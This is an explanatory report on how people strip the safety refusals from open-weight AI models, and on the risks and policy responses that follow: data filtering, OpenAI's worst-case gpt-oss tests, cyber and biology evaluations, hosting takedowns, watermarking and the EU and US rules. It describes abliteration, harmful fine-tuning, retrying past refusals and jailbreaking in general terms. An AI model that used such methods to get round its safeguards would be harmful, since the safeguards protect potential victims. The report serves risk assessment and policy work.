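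Casper and colleagues also cite work in which filtering failed to give lasting protection on narrow scientific topics, and warn that a model might work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. When O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the training text in place of the missing facts, the models often did better on the hazardous questions, perhaps because they had become more familiar with the vocabulary.

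### Which developers filter before release

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety. IBM covered this in a section of its Granite 3.3 report, and OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote roughly a paragraph on it. Alibaba and Google wrote at most three sentences about it for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The reports on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 and two other models did not mention it.

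Fewer than six of the ten developers are known to filter the way *Deep Ignorance* did, because some of the reports describe later stages of training instead of pretraining. Other companies may have filtered without reporting it. Even when a company is known to have filtered, it's hard to tell how well the filter worked. OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss proved ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues, and companies often don't report how much text they removed.

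Filtering is more established among developers of DNA and protein models than among developers of language models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded viral genomes, and some of its potentially dangerous abilities improved. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, the researchers could not tell how much of the missing ability they had restored.

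## How much danger does removal add?

Removing a model's refusals leads to harm only if someone with a harmful aim uses the altered model, gets correct help that they couldn't have found as easily elsewhere, and can do the rest of the work. How much work remains depends on the crime. A model can produce a fake sexual image of a classmate by itself, but someone who wants a biological weapon still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

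### Compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do. The steps are to identify the threat and who poses it, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily new defences could cope, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had not completed every step. None of those six could establish an added risk on its own, though that doesn't make them wrong. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still did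 not compare models systematically with the alternatives.

When the answer is already published, an altered model adds little to an attacker's simplest alternative, a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. A model can add more when the attacker needs work done, such as writing a program or finding the mistake in a failed experiment.

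An attacker could also use the same model with its safeguards intact, and in cybersecurity it may already do what they want. When British and American government testers evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, it helped develop attacks on software without any pushback, according to the technology news site The Decoder. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused such tasks, but testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the refusals by retrying a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Removing the safeguards from models like these adds almost no danger in this area. It could add more for GLM-5.3, which refused about as often as Anthropic's models before its safeguards were removed.

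An attacker could also misuse a closed model, with a jailbreak or by splitting a harmful task into questions that look innocent. Closed models are usually more capable, but the company can notice the misuse, ban the user and fix the weakness. An altered open-weight model is therefore most useful to someone whose project is long or obvious enough to attract attention on a closed model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

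Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who can't build such a model from scratch. This attacker is far better equipped than the hobbyists who publish most altered models.

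The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero and left its abilities largely intact. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology (with a web browser) and hacking. They wanted to know whether either version would reach "High" capability, OpenAI's term for capability that could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, that means being able to give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

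For biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get by manipulating a closed model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

One of the biology tests asked about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, and the altered version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The other three open-weight models scored about the same as the altered gpt-oss once the researchers had got around their refusals. On this test, removing gpt-oss's refusals therefore added almost nothing to what an attacker could already get from other downloadable models.

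On the other biology tests, the altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower than o3 on the rest. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, its average score was similar to o3's and about 3 to 5 points above that of DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

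The hacking version outscored the original on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. The original had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The hacking version still scored below o3, the only model it was compared with. On simulated computer networks, every model failed completely without hints from the researchers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-funded group could afford that many when searching public code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably expose the attacker.

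OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either subject, even after this training. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it did not give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, which probably led it to underestimate those models and overstate the danger gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses could make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried putting back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

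### How far the finding carries

The gpt-oss result is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026, because those models are much more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general ability. On this index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, o3 scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error for K2.6 and o3 overlap, and the index doesn't measure biological knowledge separately. Still, the leading open-weight models have probably passed o3, the closed model that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with.

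The change in cybersecurity is easier to see. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Wallace and colleagues had attributed most of gpt-oss's failures to general problems, such as giving up too soon or managing time badly. Improvements in general ability would therefore probably make later models better at hacking, even if nobody trained them for it.

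Wallace and colleagues warned about another limit of their approach. If developers compare each release only with the last one, small increases in danger can add up to a large one. For example, if every new open-weight model scores three points higher than its predecessor on a test of dangerous ability, the score will have risen by 30 points after ten releases. They expected that even small open-weight models could eventually reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

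### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects both what an attacker gains from an altered copy and how long defenders have to prepare. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models released since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in scores was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

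In July 2026, AISI reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Breaking into one of these networks completely takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), published by Epoch AI in October, gives a longer estimate for a newer model.

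| Source | Open-weight model | What it measured | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cybersecurity tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 |

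We can't tell from these figures whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because the tests and models differ. Sudden advances also affect the figures. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict how soon an open-weight model will match them.

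Results vary even more between individual tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its developer had trained it specifically to find such flaws. By contrast, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2.

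Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. On AISI's simulated network, a full-length run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The evaluation company Vals later found that a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins and a restricted OpenAI model about 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED story. Each attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's model. An attacker may not need the better model, since the price of one attempt with it could cover about ten with DeepSeek.

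The strongest open-weight models need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models that can run on a home graphics card catch up with the best models within a year. People who alter small models may therefore get abilities that were recently available only from a closed model.

### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help people in a laboratory, which tests of a model's knowledge can't establish. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence,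 using harmless materials and without human guidance.

On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four people with access to the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was far too small to distinguish from chance. Model users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this could also have been chance. They also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more model users than internet-only users completed the step.

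The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle cells. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on the three central tasks about 1.3 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4. That estimate would mean 87 successes instead of 66 among 1,000 novices with the internet group's success rate, with a range from about 46 to 155. Even a modest benefit could matter if many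 people tried.

This trial is still the best evidence on how capable a model that doesn't refuse makes its user. None of the models had had its refusals removed, but the companies' safety filters were off. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks of the trial. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to the help that novices could get from open-weight models in the spring of 2026, if general ability is what matters. It is a poor guide to more capable models, to people with training, or to someone who first has to equip a laboratory.

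### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models. Kapoor and colleagues include child sexual abuse material among the misuses linked to open models, and warn that the number of generated images may overwhelm the police. They analyze sexual images of real people made without consent in more detail. Such images existed long before open image models, and one automated service had used older techniques to make more than 100,000 of them. But people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, then share the model with others who have no technical skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real cases and conclude that the marginal risk is considerable.

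The fine-tuning here both removes a safeguard and teaches the model what the victim looks like. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so there is little chance of stopping people from using them. A model also doesn't have to be the most advanced to be dangerous in this way. A large share of the requests that AI Forensics recorded were sexual, which suggests that demand is high, though many of those requests may have been lawful.

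Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and no criminals were known to have succeeded with an open one. The evidence has grown since then, but most of it concerns what models can do or what criminals say. In June 2026, a security consultant said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Those hackers were using prompts, so they did not need to alter the weights. The forum listings that Lin and colleagues found are more relevant, but they show only criminals exchanging advice, not any resulting damage.

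In October 2026, a wave of serious software flaws came to light, which some people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But reported flaws can also rise because defenders are finding them first, and neither explanation implies that altered open-weight models were the cause.

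There is even less evidence of extremist misuse. NCITE's demonstrations to members of Congress showed what altered models would output, but not that any terrorist had one. Private copies leave few traces, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such use is rare.

### The argument over open release

People who want to restrict the release of capable models argue that a mistake would be permanent, since the developer cannot recall the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that open models have nearly matched closed ones in ability, but their safeguards remain far behind.

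On this view, low marginal risk in the past should not reassure us much, because small increases add up and a single catastrophic use could outweigh years of harmless ones. The Firefox result also weakens the argument that defenders can protect people by fixing flaws, since attackers can use the fix to attack anyone who has not yet installed it.

Supporters of open release point to its benefits, some of which depend on people being able to change the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers who simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech, would get distorted results from a model that refused to produce it. Hospitals and banks can adapt an open model to sensitive records without sending those records to another company. Scientists can repeat an old experiment because nobody can withdraw the model they used. AISI's Model Transparency team needs access to weights for some of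 its safety research.

Besides the objection to a few companies setting the limits, depending on the same few models is a practical danger because one flaw can affect everything built on them. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a vast number of computers because so many used Intel and ARM chips. They also caution against assuming that closed release is safe, since closed models' safeguards fail too.

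For defenders, the disagreement depends partly on who gets capable models first. Anthropic gave 13 large American companies early access to Mythos Preview. A study described in a post that Mediafax reproduces found that they went on to disclose about 120% more software flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology companies that had no access, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, so some of the improvement may reflect which companies it picked. The result supports giving defenders a head start, but it also shows why a company left out of such a programme might want an open-weight model. Vals' chief executive similarly argues that cheap models help companies test and protect their own systems.

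The two sides therefore disagree about facts as well as values. They disagree about whether defenders can repair enough in four to seven months to make a difference, including on machines whose owners are slow to install updates. They also disagree about how much more an altered open-weight model helps with a long criminal project than a closed model, whose provider might notice the project and end it. For images, the harm is already well established, but withholding future models would do little about the copies people have now.

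In biology, the most important open question is whether recent models help novices more than mid-2025 models did. Repeating the laboratory trial with a current open-weight model, before and after removing its safety fine-tuning, would measure this directly. The new trial would need many more than 153 people, or easier tasks, to detect a modest effect.

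## What can developers, hosts and governments do about it?

Developers have the most control before they publish a model's weights. Afterwards, nobody can recall every copy, but hosting platforms can make altered copies harder to find, and governments can penalise people who make, distribute or misuse them.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

A developer who plans to publish weights can first remove the model's refusals and measure how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues, writing in March 2026, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. Outside teams later removed the refusals from Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.3, but both models were already public, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them.

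The highest published price for removing a model's refusals is about $1,200, which is trivial for a company that has just trained a leading model. Measuring what the model can then do takes more work, especially if the developer also trains it to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did. There is no standard procedure for such a test. Casper and colleagues list several changes besides fine-tuning that can weaken safeguards, including merging two models and compressing one, and they say that trying every attack in every setting would cost too much. They also warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to pass ordinary safety evaluations with superficial safeguards.

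A pre-release test of how easily safeguards can be removed helps only if the developer acts on a bad result, for example by filtering the training data more strictly or delaying the release. Legitimate users lose nothing unless the developer takes such a step. The main weakness is that the test covers only the removal methods known at the time, so a reassuring result can become outdated while the weights are still public.

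### Releasing in stages, or not at all

Developers can also release a model in stages. They might start with a small group of testers, then offer the model through a company server, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. The server stage can include a fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this service as a trial before releasing the weights would usually not block harmful training examples, because the purpose is to see what people would do with them. Customers would then have little reason to disguise their intentions, and the company could still shut the service down.

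Developers can also use a split deployment, where the user's machine holds some of the model's layers and the developer's server holds the rest. The two have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can reconstruct the server's part if it is small. A developer could also tie a model to secure hardware, or publish it in encrypted form and keep the only means of preparing inputs for it. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

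Staged release gives defenders more time to prepare. It also makes legitimate users wait, although a developer can give safety researchers access first. If the last stage is full publication, anyone can then remove the safeguards, as they could after an immediate release. Staging is therefore most useful when the developer is willing to cancel the later stages.

Withholding the weights altogether is the only measure that affects everyone involved: the person who first removes the safety fine-tuning, the people who distribute the altered model and the people who use it. It also harms legitimate users the most. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report from November 2026 that examined three American companies using Chinese open-weight models. One of them, Anysphere, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, which it could not have done without the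 weights. Customers who pay to use models over the internet can be charged up to 30 times as much per token for American models as for Chinese ones.

Critics reply that one developer's restraint achieves little while others keep publishing model weights. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Someone who wants a model without refusals can start from one of those. This argument is strongest for a model no better than those people can already download, and much weaker for one that would be the first of its kind in public, since withholding it could delay the danger until another developer catches up.

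American AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Such an evaluation would be of limited use unless the evaluators first removed the model's refusals.

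### What hosting platforms can do

After release, a platform such as Hugging Face can take altered models down or restrict who may download them. According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report* mentions limits on models trained specifically for "harmful purposes" as one option. That wording would cover a model trained to write fraudulent emails more clearly than one that has merely stopped refusing. Hugging Face has content rules, but Casper and colleagues report that platforms like it can struggle to find and remove models that break such rules. In May 2026, Hugging Face still listed thousands of models openly labelled as abliterated, meaning that somebody had stripped them of refusals.

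Removing altered models from hosting platforms would affect distributors and casual users most. Most downloads come from a few accounts, so closing those accounts could interrupt most of the supply, though perhaps only briefly, because many of the models are also on other platforms. If a platform keeps the original models, people can still repeat the alteration, which can take minutes with a free tool.

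A ban would also make altered models harder to recognise. Most counts in earlier research relied on words such as "uncensored" in a model's name, and uploaders would drop those words if they led to removal. The platform would then have to test models itself. If running a short set of harmful requests took one minute of chip time per model, testing 2 million models would take about 33,000 chip-hours, or $133,000 at $4 an hour. A large platform could afford that, though big models would take much longer and many files need special software to run. The test would also flag base models that were never trained to refuse, and a person would have to decide what to do about them.

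If platforms deleted altered models, security testers, police trainers and novelists would lose easy access to models they use lawfully. A platform could limit that loss by asking people to verify their identity before downloading an altered model. Users who value privacy would object, and the free tool's developer would presumably see the requirement as another case of a few companies deciding who may have an unrestricted model.

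### Tracing where a model came from

If uploaders stop labelling altered models, a platform can still look for their origins in the weights. A fine-tuned or abliterated copy keeps most of its parent's weights nearly unchanged, while models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights. Comparing two models' weights can therefore reveal the relationship even if someone has renamed the file. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed family trees of models from weights alone, and others who developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

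Developers can make a model easier to trace by adding a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies it. Some watermarks change how the software picks each word, and a user who controls the software can turn them off. Others are built into the weights, either as a faint pattern in the numbers or as an unusual response to a particular input. These are harder to remove, but a mark strong enough to survive further training may be easier to notice or may affect the model's behaviour.

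An investigator can check for the unusual response without seeing the weights. This is useful when a company sells access to an altered model over the internet, because outsiders can then only send it inputs and study the answers.

Tracing an altered model to its parent model helps a platform find renamed copies of a model it has removed, helps developers enforce their licences, and lets researchers measure how far a model has spread. It places little burden on legitimate users, although some businesses may prefer not to reveal whose model they built on. However, it does not identify the person who altered the model, and it cannot find a copy on a private computer.

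### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the organisation that develops it and first makes it available in the EU under its own name. Providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

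Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a person who alters somebody else's model can become the provider of the altered version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

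The guidelines include a formula for estimating the computing used to train a typical large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, C is about 6.3 × 10²⁴, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. Removing the refusals by fine-tuning on 500,000 tokens, a high estimate for a hundred or so examples, takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one ten-millionth of the threshold.

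Because P is the same before and after modification, the rule amounts to a threshold on the amount of training text. Someone modifying this model would have to train it on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. Abliteration involves no further training, so it would barely count toward the threshold.

Much more ambitious attacks also stay below the limit of a third of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to try to teach their filtered models hazardous biology. The original training used 550 billion, so reaching a third would have taken about 600 times as much text. Even the attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study might stay below the limit. A budget of $1 million buys 250,000 chip-hours at $4 each, while a third of the pretraining for gpt-oss-120b took 700,000.

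If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The fine-tuning in the example used about 1/160,000 of the lower threshold.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet its computing threshold today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit because it lets most developers build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. That is true, and the rule costs ordinary businesses almost nothing. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much removing refusals changes a model's risk, because the change in risk can be large even when hardly any computing is used.

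Lowering the threshold enough to catch someone who removes refusals with 500,000 tokens would also catch a business that trains the same model on a few hundred of its own documents. A rule based on whether the modification weakened the safeguards would be better targeted, though businesses that weaken them by accident would need an exemption or a chance to repair the model. The guidelines leave some room for this, since they aren't legally binding and call for case-by-case assessment.

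Many hobbyists might fall outside even a stricter rule. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include free ones but may not include a file that an individual shares for fun. A platform that only hosts the file isn't its provider. In the guidelines' example, the provider is the developer who uploaded it.

The original developer is easier to reach. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to request that they recall a model from the market. A recall could remove a model from the developer's own page and perhaps from commercial services, but not from computers that already have a copy. So far the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose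 AI models under AI Act*.

Developers might also write licences that forbid removing safeguards, but these would be hard to enforce against anonymous users. EU law also discourages such terms, because it exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some paperwork only if their licences let anyone alter them freely. Developers may still verify users' identities before they download the model, provided the checks don't discriminate unfairly.

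Europe has a more direct rule for sexual images. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to anyone who markets a system for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures, and to anyone who uses one to make such images. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban depends on what a system does, not how much computing went into it, so a model altered with little computing is not automatically exempt. But because the ban is written for AI systems, it applies more clearly to an app than to a file of weights alone.

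### What American lawmakers have seen and proposed

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried altered models at a closed-door briefing by NCITE and the House Homeland Security Committee. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that NCITE had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

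The briefing showed that the safeguards were gone and that such models are easy to get, but not that the plans would have worked or were better than what a search engine could find. Still, committee members said it gave them new urgency about regulating AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). NCITE repeated the demonstration for all of Congress on 1 September.

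Federal policy had until then mostly favoured open release. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights instead of restricting them, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. The congressional report that Uren describes likewise recommends building up American open-weight models as an alternative to Chinese ones. Republicans on the Homeland Security Committee, which had hosted the April briefing, produced the report with the House's China committee. Building up American models might reduce dependence on China, but people can remove the safety training from those models too.

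Most of the safety bills proposed in 2026 are aimed at large developers:

| Proposal | Main power | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Homeland Security could order top AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models | A company could stop its own servers, but not other people's copies |
| Senate draft, September | Washington could block unsafe models, and companies would owe a duty of care | Could work if officials act before publication |
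| Anthropic's draft, shared by November | A federal judge could halt a model at the Commerce Department's request | Could work before publication, but only for extreme risks |

Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the House bill would also make companies build the technical means to suspend their systems. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so it could also limit what states do about altered models.

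Anthropic's draft has the most detailed conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft builds on a framework covering only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These limits protect small developers and most open releases. They also leave out fake sexual images, the best-documented harm from altered models, and anyone who removes a model's safety training at home.

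State laws have a similar gap. California's SB 53 applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including their own later fine-tuning. Training the 70-billion-weight model in the European example would take about one-sixteenth of that. The law also doesn't cover a person who spends a few dollars removing the refusals from a larger model, because that person hasn't done the training it regulates. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also targets large developers.

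It is unclear whether any of the federal proposals will pass. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for safety rules on the most advanced models. But the firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican president in office.

### Hardware and users

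Foreign developers are harder for American law to reach. Khawam (2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one possible chokepoint, because a trillion-weight model needs a machine that few people own. Chip controls can slow the training of such models abroad and limit who can run altered copies at scale. But they also raise costs for lawful foreign businesses, and they don't affect the small models that run on laptops and make up much of the supply of altered models.

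Governments can also act against people who use altered models to commit crimes. This leaves lawful users alone, but it usually comes late, because no company is watching for warning signs. The police cannot get records of a conversation on someone's laptop from a developer, but if they seize the laptop, they may find the model and the conversation on it. NCITE therefore goes too far when it describes prompts and answers on a private machine as untraceable by anyone, including the police.
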